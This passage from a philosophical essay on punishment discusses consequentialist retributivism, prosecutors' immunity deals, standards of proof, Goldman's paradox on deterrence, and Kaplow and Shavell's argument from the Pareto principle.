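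A consequentialist can still count wrongful punishment as a special evil, separate from the pain it causes. If its badness is J, framing the man has a total badness of 100k + J and refusing has a total badness of 250k, so the judge should refuse if J is greater than 150k. This at least takes account of what the state would be doing to him. But a mob might threaten to seize the courthouse if she refuses and hang two innocent people after its own sham trials. If those hangings also count as wrongful punishments, J counts twice against refusing and only once against framing him. To refuse, the judge would have to give special importance to the injustice that she herself would commit. Feldman's ranking of outcomes does not allow this because it is the same for everyone.

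## Freeing one offender to convict three: maximizing deserved punishment

In September 2003 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, tried to stop federal prosecutors from making most plea bargains, in which a defendant pleads guilty or gives evidence in return for a lighter charge or sentence. His *Memo Regarding Policy On Charging Of Criminal Defendants* (Ashcroft 2003) ordered them to charge and pursue "the most serious, readily provable offense" in every case, with limited exceptions. He argued that the charges someone faces should not depend on which prosecutor gets the case.

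Ashcroft's order seems to have changed very little. *Attorneys deny that Ashcroft policy affects pleas* (2003), a release by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, reports a poll that December in which most prosecutors' offices said they were already doing what Ashcroft wanted. A later Department of Justice memorandum replaced Ashcroft's, but the Department of Justice (2025) has since returned to his rule, at least where a case has no unusual facts.

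Cahill (2007), in *Retributive Justice in the Real World*, thinks the policy failed because it had the retributivist aim of fair, uniform and deserved punishment for every offender but no plan for funding it. Ashcroft knew that no office has the resources to try everyone. He let supervisors approve exceptions when an important investigation depended on a defendant's help, or when one very long trial would leave an overburdened office able to finish far fewer cases. But he gave no rule for deciding when an exception was worth making, so prosecutors kept using their own judgment. Between 2003 and 2006, about 15% of people convicted in federal court got a lighter sentence for helping to prosecute someone else.

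Cahill finds the same gap in retributivist philosophy. Retributivists have written a great deal about what offenders deserve but very little about what officials should do when they cannot punish all of them as they deserve.

### The getaway driver's offer

Suppose four people rob a bank. The getaway driver deserves 5 years in prison, and the three robbers who threatened the staff deserve 10 years each. The prosecutor is certain to convict the driver. But the robbers wore masks, so each has only a 20% chance of conviction without the driver's testimony and a 90% chance with it. The driver will testify only if he goes free.

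If the prosecutor refuses, she can expect 5 deserved years from the driver and 3 × 0.2 × 10 = 6 from the robbers, or 11 altogether. If she accepts, she gets nothing from the driver and can expect 3 × 0.9 × 10 = 27 from the robbers. The deal would be worth making even if his testimony raised the chance of conviction only to 37%.

A utilitarian prosecutor would probably accept too, because the robbers are more dangerous than the driver. The choice is harder for a retributivist, who would have to deliberately free a man she is sure deserves five years.

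Russell Christopher, a legal scholar, argued in *The Prosecutor's Dilemma* (2003) that retributivism cannot accommodate offers to testify in exchange for immunity. In his example, a prisoner offers to testify against two equally guilty confederates. If the prosecutor accepts, he breaks his duty to punish the prisoner, and if he refuses, he breaks his duty to punish the confederates. Christopher finds the same conflict in three other retributivist principles. He also argues that retributivists' preferred method for settling conflicts between principles would require the prosecutor to refuse the offer and then punish nobody, not even the prisoner who made it. A criminal could then win immunity just by proposing a deal. Christopher concludes that the fault lies with retributivism, not with the deals.

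Cahill thinks this goes too far. We sometimes restrict one person's freedom to protect another's, and nobody infers that freedom is an incoherent value. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks we can give up some deserved punishment in one case to get more of it in others. Many retributivists do not think this, and Christopher's argument is aimed at them.

### An absolute duty, a threshold or a total

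Cahill describes three models of how a retributivist official might decide. On the absolutist model, the state has a duty to give every offender it has identified the full punishment he deserves. The prosecutor must turn the driver down, and she may not even offer him four years instead of five. Cahill calls this a practical fiasco. The driver goes to prison and the worse criminals probably escape, because the police happened to have better evidence against him. Prosecutors would also have a reason not to look for evidence against anyone else, since finding it would create a duty they might not have the resources to fulfill.

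On the threshold model, the duty normally binds but gives way when obeying it would have bad enough results. Michael Moore holds such a view and allows immunity and plea bargains only where prosecutors need them "to punish some very deserving criminals". He does not say how deserving the criminals must be, so the prosecutor does not know whether three bank robbers qualify.

Under the third model, consequentialist retributivism, officials should bring about as much deserved punishment as they can, even if that means giving up some in particular cases. The prosecutor should therefore take the deal, because 27 is more than 11. Moore had described this position without adopting it, and Cahill believed he was the first to defend it explicitly.

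He compares the models again with an imaginary police department that cannot afford to arrest everyone:

| Crime | Sentence | Offenders | Arrests of the wrong person | Cost per arrest | Cost per deserved month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 225 months | 4 | 10% | $1,080 | $6 |
| Aggravated battery | 50 months | 200 | 5% | $225 | $5 |
| Car theft | 30 months | 280 | 20% | $450 | $25 |
| Shoplifting, escaped | 1 month | 220 | 20% | $450 | $750 |
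| Shoplifting, caught in the act | 1 month | 220 | 0% | $100 | $100 |

The figures in the last column depend on the assumptions that courts convict everyone the police arrest and that a month served by an innocent person cancels out a month served by a guilty one. Twenty arrests for battery cost $4,500. Nineteen guilty people serve a total of 950 months and one innocent person serves 50, which leaves a net 900 months at $5 each.

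Cahill thinks an absolutist department would try to punish as many offenders as possible, since its duty to punish a shoplifter is as strict as its duty to punish a murderer. It would start with the shoplifters it can catch in the act. A department using the threshold model would start with murderers, whose crimes are the most serious, and then move on to battery. A department that maximized deserved punishment would start with battery, because that yields the most deserved punishment for the resources used.

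Suppose the budget is $22,000. The absolutist department spends all of it on 220 shoplifters and produces 220 months of deserved punishment. The threshold department makes four arrests for murder and 78 for battery, for an expected total of 4,230 months after subtracting months of undeserved punishment. The maximizing department makes 97 arrests for battery, for an expected total of 4,365, and leaves all four murderers free.

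Cahill is right that the absolutist result is silly. But hardly any retributivist would let four murderers go to gain 135 months of punishment for battery, so on Cahill's own figures the threshold model looks better than the one he prefers. He could reply that punishing a murderer is worth more than a sentence of 225 months suggests, and his model does allow some months to count for more than others. The result then depends heavily on how much weight each punishment gets. Retributivists can usually say which of two crimes is worse, but maximizing requires them to say how much worse. Even the prosecutor's sum works only if ten deserved years are worth exactly twice as much as five.

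Cahill admits the difficulty and suggests using the sentences in the criminal code as an approximation of what offenders deserve, provided that none exceeds it. But he points out that a legislature trying to maximize deserved punishment might set sentences too high so that plea bargains would bring them down to about the right level. The code would then be a poor measure of desert, and anyone convicted at trial would serve more time than he deserved.

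His main objection to the threshold model is that it is arbitrary. The model lets consequences override duty once enough is at stake, but nobody can say how much is enough or why one more robber should make the difference. Larry Alexander added that people could manipulate a threshold. If officials may torture someone only to save at least a certain number of people, and they are one short, they can acquire the right to torture by moving one more person into danger.

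Moore answers that consequences count all along and eventually outweigh the duty, just as the water at the bottom of a dam contributes to the flood even though none spills over until the water reaches the top. He adds that the threshold can exist even if nobody can say exactly where it is, since there are heaps of stones even though nobody can say how many stones make a heap. Cahill replies that whether a prosecutor may free a criminal matters a great deal, unlike whether some stones are a heap.

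Prosecutors do need clearer guidance than Moore gives them. But someone who maximizes deserved punishment has to decide how much it is worth compared with money, safety and the suffering of the innocent, and those relative values are no easier to justify than a threshold. *Punishment for the Greater Good* (Wallace-Wolf, 2025), a review of law professor Adam Kolber's book of the same name, argues similarly that consequentialists and retributivists both have to rely on intuition when they weigh one value against another, so the need for intuition favours neither side.

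### Dolinko's charge of incoherence

In 1997 David Dolinko argued that nobody can be both a consequentialist and a retributivist, at least as Moore understood retributivism. Moore holds that deserved punishment is good in itself. If that is why the state should punish the robbers, it is punishing them for the sake of a good result. But someone who justifies punishment by one of its results has no obvious right to ignore the others, such as safer banks, a large public expense and children who grow up without their fathers.

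Yet Moore wants to ignore punishment's other good consequences. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* quotes him as saying that because punishing the guilty achieves justice, "reference to any other good consequences is beside the point", and he calls them "a happy surplus". Dolinko concluded that claiming punishment is good makes relevant exactly the considerations that the claim about desert excludes.

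Cahill agrees that the two claims conflict, but argues that a consequentialist retributivist needs only the first. Such a retributivist can say that deserved punishment is good in itself, that undeserved punishment is bad in itself, and that other goods and evils may outweigh either. Desert is then one of several reasons to punish. This view isn't contradictory, though Moore would have to give up something he believes to accept it.

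Dolinko had foreseen part of this reply. He noted that someone who wants punishment only to deter crime might also think it good in itself that the guilty suffer, and regard this as a lucky extra. He concluded that believing deserved punishment is good does not make someone a retributivist unless its goodness is the reason for punishing or what makes punishing permissible. Cahill answers that there is a position in between, on which the goodness of deserved punishment strongly influences the decision without being the whole justification. He seems right, because a judge who punished only to deter would send the harmless rapist to his tropical island, while a consequentialist retributivist would send him to prison unless the costs were too great.

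Whether her view counts as retributivist depends on which part of retributivism one means. She thinks that desert gives a reason to punish even when nothing else is gained, so she accepts what positive retributivists claim about reasons, though she rejects their stronger claim that the state has a duty to punish in each case as it comes. But she cannot accept negative retributivism, because for her the punishment of an innocent person is only a bad outcome, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Cahill himself concedes that on his view desert will nearly always be sufficient for punishment and, in rare cases, not necessary. The state may therefore sometimes punish people who don't deserve it, which negative retributivism forbids.

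Others have noticed how far the view has moved toward consequentialism. Wallace-Wolf quotes Kolber's remark that believing in the value of deserved punishment is compatible with "a kind of 'impure' consequentialism", and Kaplow and Shavell, two critics of retributivism, thought that a complete retributive theory would probably have to be consequentialist in structure. Cahill also accepts that his view loses the old answer to people who ask why they should pay for prisons, which is that the state has a duty to punish and so must find the money. If deserved punishment is one good among many, someone has to show that it is a better use of the money than feeding the hungry, and that the state should provide it rather than private individuals.

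### Moore's concession about institutions

Moore never fully adopted consequentialist retributivism, but Cahill reports that he moved some way towards it. In a 2007 article, Moore wrote that on justifying the general institutions of criminal law, "I take us all to be consequentialists". He called this conclusion troublesome for someone who had spent his life defending duties that do not depend on results.

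Moore's reason was that a legislature dividing up a budget does not intend any particular criminal to go free, though it knows that some will whatever it does. He thinks the strict duties of morality govern what people do intentionally, or what they knowingly do to particular individuals, so those duties do not apply to this choice. They still bind police officers, prosecutors and judges.

This division of labour looks like Rawls's, except that Moore's legislators count deserved punishment among the good results. The getaway driver case shows a problem with it. Legislators who wanted to maximize deserved punishment would pass a law allowing prosecutors to offer immunity. But a prosecutor with a strict duty to punish the driver would have to refuse to offer it, except in the extreme cases that Moore's threshold allows. Conscientious prosecutors could therefore hardly ever use a law that the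 legislators had good reason to pass.

Moore could avoid this by saying that officials have duties only because institutions work best when officials obey them, and that immunity deals are an exception that improves the results. He mentions a view like this and calls it a "government house" morality, meaning one that the people in charge teach to others without sharing its reasons. But he says he still believes individuals have real duties.

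The difficulty may be that prosecutors belong with neither legislators nor judges. Cahill notes that Rawls, who compared legislators with judges, never says which of them a prosecutor resembles. A prosecutor decides what happens to a particular defendant, as a judge does, but also has to divide too little money among too many cases, as a legislature does. If limited money excuses the legislature from strict duties, it seems that it should sometimes excuse the prosecutor too.

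A retributivist could also say that desert should determine what the criminal law forbids and how severely it punishes, but not how it is enforced. Police and prosecutors would then choose cases to prevent the most crime, and would take the driver's deal if it made banks safer. Cahill grants that this is consistent. But more than nine in ten American convictions come from guilty pleas, most of them the result of bargains, so a theory of punishment that ignores bargaining gives little guidance on who actually gets punished or how much.

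### Framing the driver's sister

The prosecutor assumed that the driver would tell the truth. Suppose that one of the three men he names is innocent, and that the jury can't tell. With the deal, the prosecutor can expect 18 deserved years from the two guilty robbers and 9 undeserved years from the innocent man. Without it, she can expect 9 deserved years (including the driver's 5) and 2 undeserved years. If each undeserved year cancels one deserved year, the deal is still better, by 9 to 7. If each cancels two, refusing the deal is better, by 5 to 0.

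She does not know that the man is innocent, and any system that relies on witnesses will sometimes make this mistake. The trade-off is worse when she does know. Suppose the driver refuses every offer but is devoted to his sister, who knew nothing about the robbery. The prosecutor could fabricate a case against the sister, have her imprisoned, and promise to release her after a year if her brother testifies. The driver would serve his own 5 years, and the robbers would serve an expected 27. The total would be 32 deserved years and one undeserved year, compared with 11 deserved years if the prosecutor leaves the sister alone. To reach the right answer, that the prosecutor should leave her alone, a consequentialist retributivist must hold that an undeserved year is more than 21 times as bad as a deserved year is good.

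She can say that, but if the driver could identify six robbers, the number would have to be more than 42. Whatever number she fixes, convicting a large enough gang would justify punishing the sister. Feldman's formula had the same problem with the mob, except that here the innocent person is punished to do more retributive justice. Cahill concedes that his approach might let prosecutors punish some people too much in order to punish others as they deserve. He also sees that if the criminal law itself followed the approach, it might allow someone to kill an innocent person to stop a third person from killing two others.

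Kolber, whose own theory gives deserved punishment no value in itself, thinks that most retributivists have no grounds to complain. As Ryu and Sewell (2025) present his argument in *Punishing to Send a Message*, retributivists have two options. They can say that nobody may ever punish an innocent person, which is absurd if the alternative is terrible enough. Or they can accept a threshold, as Moore does in allowing the torture of an innocent person to save a city from a nuclear bomb. In that case they and the consequentialists are "just haggling over the price", since they disagree only about how bad the alternative must be.

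Ryu and Sewell reply that the dispute is not only about how high the stakes must be to justify framing the sister. A threshold retributivist thinks that the sister has a right not to go to prison and that the robbers don't. If the stakes ever became high enough to justify framing her, the state would still have infringed her right, and would have something to regret that it does not have when it punishes the robbers. Kolber says that consequentialists can feel regret too, but on his theory, if the sister and a robber suffer equally, there is equal reason to regret both. Consequentialist retributivists do better than Kolber on this point, since they think the sister's punishment is bad and the robber's is good. But they can't explain why the prosecutor should refuse to commit one injustice that would prevent several.

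### Rewriting duties as things to maximize

Some philosophers think a consequentialist can explain even this. To "consequentialize" a moral theory is to rewrite it so that its duties become things to maximize. Cahill mentions a debate about whether every theory can be rewritten this way, involving James Dreier, Jennie Louise and Douglas Portmore among others, but he doesn't take a side.

The method is to make the value function agent-relative, so that it can vary from person to person. The judge who faces the mob may then rank the outcome in which she frames a man below the outcome in which the mob hangs two men after sham trials, even though a bystander would rank them the other way round. Suppose every wrongful hanging has a badness of 100 from everyone's point of view, and that committing one herself adds 500 from hers. Framing the man then has a badness of 600 for her, and letting the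 mob hang two men has a badness of 200. She should refuse, and should go on refusing unless the mob would hang more than six people. (The function also has to mention times. Otherwise she would have to frame one man today if that were the only way to stop herself from framing seven next week.)

The same device works for the prosecutor. Let K be the extra badness, measured in deserved years, that she attaches to herself letting a guilty person go. Accepting the driver's offer is worth 27 - K to her and refusing is worth 11, so she should accept if K is less than 16. If K is zero, she is a consequentialist retributivist of Cahill's kind. If K is large but finite, she has a threshold, and if K outweighs everything else, she is an absolutist. This makes Moore's analogy of the dam more plausible than Cahill allows. The number of robbers matters all along, but it changes her decision only once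 the extra deserved punishment from convicting them exceeds K. K may be hard to determine, but there is nothing mysterious about one reason being decisive until a stronger one outweighs it.

One could take this to show that retributivism and consequentialism are compatible. A retributivist prosecutor who refuses the deal brings about the outcome that is best relative to her, so she maximizes value just as a consequentialist does.

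But the recipe is too easy, because it works for almost any list of forbidden acts, even a rule against stepping on the cracks in the pavement. If we rank every outcome in which a person commits a forbidden act below every outcome in which she doesn't, and tell her to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available, the result will agree with the original list. We put a high number on the judge's own act of framing because we already believed that she must not do it, so the number can't be our reason for believing it.

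The rewritten theory also lacks what draws many people to consequentialism, a single aim that everyone shares and that never requires anyone to stand by while things get worse by its standard. If two judges each have an agent-relative function, the first must refuse to frame one man even when her refusal will lead the second to frame two. Each does what is best relative to herself, but more men are framed than needed to be. This may be the correct view of morality, but retributivists already held it.

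So consequentializing reconciles the two theories only if "consequentialism" is defined broadly enough to include nearly every other moral theory. It is still useful because it requires retributivists who believe in thresholds to say roughly how much weight they give to their own wrongdoing.

### How sure a court should be

Even officials who would never frame anyone will punish some innocent people by mistake. Critics argue from this that an absolutist contradicts herself. If the state must never punish the innocent, it must not hold trials, since some will go wrong. But without trials it can't do its duty to punish the guilty. Moore answers that the duty not to punish the innocent forbids only punishing them intentionally or knowingly, and that a legislature that foresees some errors has not broken it. That seems a fair answer to the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't tell a court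 how much risk of error to accept.

A simple calculation does, once we know how bad the two possible errors are. Let the badness of acquitting a guilty person be 1, let the badness of convicting an innocent one be r, and let correct verdicts have no badness. Suppose the evidence makes it likely to degree p that the defendant is guilty. If the court convicts him, there is a chance of 1 - p that he is innocent, so the expected badness is r(1 - p). If it acquits him, the expected badness is p. Convicting is therefore better when

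r(1 - p) < p, or equivalently p > r/(1 + r).

If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the court should convict anyone who is more likely guilty than not. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". If we read this as setting r at 10, the court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Suppose there are eleven defendants, ten of them guilty, with the same evidence against each. On Blackstone's ratio, convicting them all, which punishes one innocent person, is as bad as acquitting them all, which frees ten guilty ones. *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* notes that people routinely interpret proof beyond a reasonable doubt as a probability of 90 to 95%. A standard of 95% corresponds to an r of 19.

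The rule doesn't set the value of r, and the theories differ on what it should be. Kolber holds that punishing an innocent person is no worse in itself than equal suffering by a guilty one. According to Ryu and Sewell, he admits that his theory has no deep explanation of the high standard of proof, and defends keeping that standard for now because abandoning it quickly might cause disruption. Retributivists seem better able to explain the standard, since they can say that an undeserved conviction is a far worse injustice than an undeserved acquittal. But Cahill observes that they disagree about whether it is worse at all.

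In his example of the police department, Cahill let one undeserved month cancel one deserved month. This implies an r of 1, and a court that followed it would convict people on a probability of 51%. He says that counting undeserved months two or three times as heavily would not change the order of the department's priorities, which is correct. With Blackstone's ratio, however, the results are very different. Nine out of ten people arrested for murder are guilty, and 90% is just below 91%, so each arrest for murder now does more harm than good on average. Car theft is much worse. The department should pursue only battery and the shoplifters it catches in the act. (Real courts would release many of the innocent people the police arrested, which Cahill's example leaves out.)

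### Kolber on everything else that has to be true

In his 2024 book, Kolber uses the high standard of proof to argue against retributivists. A jury has to be sure that the defendant did what the law forbids. But for a retributivist, the punishment is justified only if several other things are also true: people have free will and are morally responsible for what they do, punishment is an appropriate response to wrongdoing, the defendant's act was really wrong, and the sentence is proportionate to it. If any of these conditions fails, the state is punishing someone who does not deserve it, just as it does when it convicts the wrong person.

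Suppose there are nine such conditions and a retributivist is 95% confident of each. If they are independent, her confidence that all nine hold is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63%, well below Blackstone's 91%. By the rule above, she may punish only if convicting the undeserving is less than 1.7 times as bad as freeing the deserving. To reach 91%, she would need to be about 99% sure of every condition, including the existence of free will, which philosophers have disputed for more than two thousand years. Kolber concludes that retributivists must reconsider either the criminal standard of proof or their retributivism.

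They can object that the conditions are not independent. Someone who is right that people have free will is more likely to be right that they are morally responsible, so multiplying the nine figures makes the result too low. Kolber replies that we should estimate each probability on the assumption that the other conditions hold. The calculation is correct if we take the conditions in order and assume the earlier ones each time, but then some of the figures should be well above 95%. Ryu and Sewell add that such estimates are harder to make, though they agree with Kolber that a good deal of uncertainty would probably remain.

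Retributivists might also apply the high standard only to the facts of the case. *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, a reply to an earlier version of Kolber's argument, doubts that retributivists need such high confidence in desert as a whole, but accepts the usual standard for deciding whether a defendant committed the crime. This makes some sense, because juries can investigate whether a man was at the bank, and a demanding standard makes them do it properly, but no trial could settle whether he had free will. But a person who goes to prison without deserving it suffers the same injustice whether the mistake was about his alibi or about free will. A retributivist who considers the first mistake ten times as bad as letting a guilty man go needs a reason to care less about the second.

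Ryu and Sewell offer one, on behalf of a different theory. They think punishment is justified by the message of condemnation it sends, and that the state has a duty to condemn serious wrongs. A strict standard for the facts makes the message more credible, because it shows that the state does not condemn people lightly. If the state applied the same standard to the problem of free will, it could never condemn anyone. They accept that this requires a smaller moral difference between punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty than many retributivists have thought there is.

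Kolber's argument is most damaging to people who hold the claim Cahill gave up, that only desert can justify punishment. For them, a 37% chance that a robber doesn't deserve prison is a 37% chance that nothing justifies keeping him there. A consequentialist retributivist can say that even if nobody has free will, locking up the robber still keeps him from robbing another bank. She can weigh that benefit against his years in prison, which she would have to count as undeserved and which might outweigh it.

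## The rarely caught offender: when the deserved penalty is too small to deter

The prosecutor in the bank robbery could not count on convicting the robbers, and robbers also know that conviction is uncertain. If offenders expect to escape punishment, the penalty they deserve may be too small to deter them.

Suppose a theft gains the thief 60 and costs the victim 100, since thieves rarely sell things for what they were worth to their owners. The police catch one thief in five. If a thief deserves a fine equal to the victim's loss, the fine is 100, but someone planning a theft faces an expected fine of only 100/5 = 20. He can therefore expect to profit by 60 - 20 = 40.

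To deter the thief, the fine has to be more than 300, because a fifth of 300 is 60. A fine of 500 would deter him and make the expected fine equal to the victim's loss, so theft would still be worthwhile only for people who gain more from the goods than the owner loses. But a thief who pays 500 pays five times what he deserves, in effect paying for four other people's thefts as well as his own.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the state should punish in order to prevent crime but never more than the offender deserves. A fine of 100 or less doesn't deter, and a fine above 300 is far more than the thief deserves. Fines in between are the worst of all, since they are undeserved and still don't work. (Some sentencing codes treat the deserved penalty as a range, which gives legislators more room, but a range would have to be very wide to help here.)

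### Goldman's paradox

Alan Goldman argued in 1979 that this problem defeats combined theories in general. He thought a theory of punishment must set a reasonable limit on severity and allow the benefits of punishing to outweigh the burdens. Retributivists set a limit, but punishments within it may prevent too little crime to outweigh the burdens they impose. Utilitarians require the benefits to outweigh the burdens, but cannot guarantee a limit. Combining the theories doesn't help, because no punishment for the thief meets both requirements.

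Goldman based his limit on rights. Pomona College's *Goldman's Paradox* (2024) quotes him as saying that a criminal forfeits "just those rights that one violates (or an equivalent set)". Someone who steals fifty dollars loses his right to fifty dollars of his own and his right not to suffer something as bad as the distress of being robbed, but he keeps all his other rights. On this view, the thief in our example forfeits 100, and taking another 400 from him wrongs him in much the same way as fining an innocent person 400.

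Pomona College presents the paradox as two arguments. In the first, the state must do what is necessary to protect the public, which requires punishing severely enough to deter. In the second, the state must not punish anyone beyond the equivalent of his crime, and only punishments beyond that point deter, so the state must not punish severely enough to deter.

One reply is that the thief knew about the fine of 500 and chose to take the risk. This answers Hart's worry about fairness, since the thief could have avoided the fine by obeying the law. But he could have avoided an announced penalty of 5,000 or life in prison the same way. If his choice makes the fine of 500 acceptable, we need some other reason to rule out the harsher penalties.

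Someone might instead allow punishments somewhat worse than the crime, on the ground that the offender, unlike the victim, is guilty. But any fixed limit will be too low if offenders are hard enough to catch. A limit of four times the victim's loss would permit a fine of 400, enough to deter our thief. If the police caught only one thief in ten, however, the fine would have to exceed 600.

Pomona College's *Goldman on combined theories* lists another objection Goldman considered: that excessive punishment is a lesser evil than the vigilante justice that would replace it. This resembles Byas's case of the blasphemy law. If the state may overpunish thieves because vigilantes would treat them worse, the vigilantes decide how much punishment a thief gets.

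The paradox seems stronger as a warning about results than as a charge of inconsistency. Almost everyone who accepts a limit on punishment believes that the state must do what it can within that limit to protect the public, rather than whatever is necessary. Under their theory, the state clearly may not impose the fine of 500.

Its answer about the fine of 100 is more troubling. Hart's theory, as Goldman understood it, requires every justified punishment to have good effects. If a fine of 100 deters nobody and does no other good, a combined theory of this kind forbids it too, and the state may not punish thieves at all. A positive retributivist would avoid this result, since she has a reason to fine the thief anyway, but the fine still wouldn't deter theft.

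Goldman's argument also assumes that deserved punishments don't deter people. Our example makes this true by giving the thief nothing to fear but the fine. Many real people would not steal for 60 even if the fine were 10, because they think stealing is wrong or dread a conviction. The problem is most serious for profitable crimes that offenders usually get away with.

### Catching more thieves

The state can also deter thieves by catching more of them. With a fine of 100, theft stops paying once the police catch more than three thieves in five, over three times as many as before. Goldman mentioned this option, along with improving social conditions so that people have less to gain from crime. If better jobs reduced the thief's gain from 60 to 15, the original fine and police force would be enough to deter him.

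Better detection should appeal to retributivists for their own reasons, since four thieves in five now get none of the punishment they deserve. But Cahill quotes Kenneth Avio's complaint that retributivists don't say how to divide money between catching offenders and punishing them.

A theft lowers total well-being by 40, since the victim loses 100 and the thief gains 60. The fine doesn't change this total, because it only moves money from the thief to the public. If extra police cost 30 for each theft they prevent, even someone who cares only about well-being would rather hire them than put up with the thefts. If they cost 50, putting up with the thefts is better. But a fine of 500 would prevent the same thefts without extra police, so a utilitarian would prefer it in either case, other things being equal.

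She would have no reason to stop there. A fine of 7,000 would deter thieves even if the police caught only one in a hundred, and the state could dismiss most of the police who look for thieves. Practical problems would eventually get in the way, because many thieves could not pay and a mistaken conviction would ruin an innocent person. But neither problem is that 7,000 is too much for a theft of 100.

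Raising the fine and raising the detection rate are interchangeable in this arithmetic, but they may not be in practice. According to a Pomona College summary of her views, the economist Jennifer Doleac thinks the research shows that increasing the chance of catching offenders deters crime more than increasing severity does. If she is right, enlarging the police force may deter a thief much more than raising the fine from 100 to 500. For crimes of this kind, the state may then be able to deter offenders effectively without punishing them more than they deserve. More policing still costs money, and it helps less with offences that are hard to detect however many officers the state employs.

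### A town where everyone is thief and victim

Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, argue that anyone who gives weight to a notion of fairness, such as the principle that offenders should get the punishment they deserve, must sometimes favour a law that makes everyone worse off. They define a notion of fairness as any principle that depends at least partly on something other than people's well-being.

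They understand well-being very broadly, so that it covers anything people value, including a wish to see justice done if they happen to have one. They also accept what economists call the weak Pareto principle:

A policy is socially preferable to an alternative whenever it would leave every single person better off.

(A stronger version requires only that at least one person be better off and nobody worse off.)

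To illustrate their argument with the theft, imagine a town in which each person can steal once and be stolen from once, and the state divides the money from fines equally among everyone. If the fine is 100, everyone steals. Each person gains 60 as a thief, loses 100 as a victim, pays 20 in fines on average and gets 20 back, for a net loss of 40. If the fine is 500, nobody steals, so nobody loses anything.

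| Policy | Does theft pay? | Average loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 100, one thief in five caught | Yes | 40 |
| Fine of 100, more than three in five caught | No | Cost of the extra police |
| Fine of 500, one thief in five caught | No | 0 |

The deserved fine leaves everyone worse off than if there had been no thefts, by 20 for people who escape the police and by 120 for people who are caught. Everyone in the town therefore has a reason to vote for the fine of 500, and a legislator who rejects it because it is undeserved violates the Pareto principle.

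A legislator who gives desert any weight at all risks making everyone worse off. Most people who care about desert also care about well-being, and would raise the fine above the deserved level to avoid a loss of 40 each. But suppose a legislator would accept a loss of up to 10 per person to keep fines at the deserved level, and that enough extra police would cost 5 per person. She will keep the fine at 100 and hire the police, and everyone will be 5 worse off than under the fine of 500. If she would accept a loss of only 1, the same thing happens when the police cost one half. Kaplow and Shavell describe a case of this kind, in which the fair fine for littering is $50 but a fine of $75 would allow the town to employ fewer officers and lower everyone's taxes.

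Kaplow and Shavell think this should trouble people who believe in fairness. In a later article, *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003), they ask "to whom one is being fair" if everyone ends up worse off. They add that someone who values fairness out of respect for people's freedom would be imposing a rule that everyone would reject.

### Real thieves and real victims

Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher and legal scholar, objected that no such town exists in *Critical notice too much invested to quit* (2004), his review of the book in which Kaplow and Shavell developed their argument. According to Kaplow and Shavell's *Notes on Welfarist Versus Deontological Principles* (2004), he also objected that principles of fairness concern people in different positions, such as a wrongdoer and his victim, and that an example in which everyone is in the same position leaves this out.

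Kaplow and Shavell reply that a principle that fails in a simple case is a bad principle, however rarely the case arises. They also think simple cases of this kind are the right ones to use. The Golden Rule and Kant's test of whether we could want everyone to act as we do both require us to imagine ourselves in other people's positions. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, each person in a town is a thief once and a victim once, so everyone has to consider both positions. The example still contains wrongdoers and victims, even though the same people fill both roles.

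When the thieves and the victims are different people, the Pareto principle no longer favours either fine, because thieves who escape do better under the lower one, gaining 60 each. A thief who pays the deserved fine loses 40 overall, so he would have been better off if a fine of 500 had kept him from stealing. Kaplow and Shavell remark that the only people who benefit from a fairer system may be criminals who get away with their crimes, and this is true in our example.

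It is right, however, only because the fine of 500 deters everyone, so the state never collects it and nobody is punished more than he deserves. Consequentialist retributivists, who want people to be treated as they deserve, would not object to the higher fine and might prefer it, since the lower fine leaves most thieves unpunished. The town is a problem mainly for people who think the state may not even threaten an undeserved punishment.

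A limit on punishment matters most to someone who steals despite the penalty and has to pay it. Suppose that one person in ten gives in to temptation despite the fine of 500. The average loss is then only 4, far better than 40, but one person in fifty pays 500. Everyone's prospects are better than under the deserved fine, although some people will end up much worse off. Kaplow and Shavell find it compelling to judge laws by people's prospects, and say that they could also make their argument with cases in which everyone actually ends up worse off under the deserved penalty. The littering example is such a case if everyone litters so often that they all pay about the same number of fines, but a law that punishes a few people very severely to keep everyone else safe is not.

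A thief facing a fine of 500 can fairly say that his better prospects last year don't show that he deserves the fine now. If good prospects were enough, they might also justify the lower standard of proof in Smilansky's argument.

Kaplow and Shavell have a further argument that doesn't depend on the town. Courts make mistakes, so more crimes and more trials mean more innocent people punished. A state that gives up deterrence to punish justly might therefore produce more unjust punishment than one that punishes unjustly on purpose. Suppose there are 1,000 opportunities for theft, the courts fine one thief in five, and they fine one innocent person for every twenty thieves they fine. With the deserved fine of 100, there are 1,000 thefts, and ten innocent people pay a total of 1,000. If a fine of 500 left only ten thefts, two thieves would each pay 400 too much, and there would be a one in ten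 chance that an innocent person paid 500. The expected total of undeserved fines would then be 850, but with twelve thefts it would be 1,020. The higher fine produces less injustice only if it prevents nearly 99 of every 100 thefts, which no fine is likely to do.

### Why a retributivist might reject the Pareto principle

Kaplow and Shavell point out that Ripstein's objections to the town don't affect a more general proof they published in 2001, which doesn't require people to be in the same position. Taggart (2016) sets out the proof in detail in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, and a simple case shows how it works.

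In one possible outcome, a court takes 100 from a thief, and the trial uses up the money. In another, the thief gets away and drops 100 down a drain. Everyone is as well off in one outcome as in the other, but someone who thinks deserved punishment is good in itself must rank the first higher. If everyone in the second outcome also gets an extra penny, and a tiny benefit makes only a tiny difference to how good an outcome is, the first still ranks higher, although everyone in it is a penny worse off.

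Some critics reject the assumption about tiny benefits. A legislator could let fairness count only when the Pareto principle doesn't settle the matter, so that she never chooses a law that is worse for everyone. Kaplow and Shavell call this odd. She must ignore fairness when a law benefits everyone, even if one person gains only a penny, but if that person loses a penny instead, fairness counts and may decide the question. A legislator might understandably care whether anyone has a complaint, but the loss of a penny seems a poor reason to start considering what thieves deserve.

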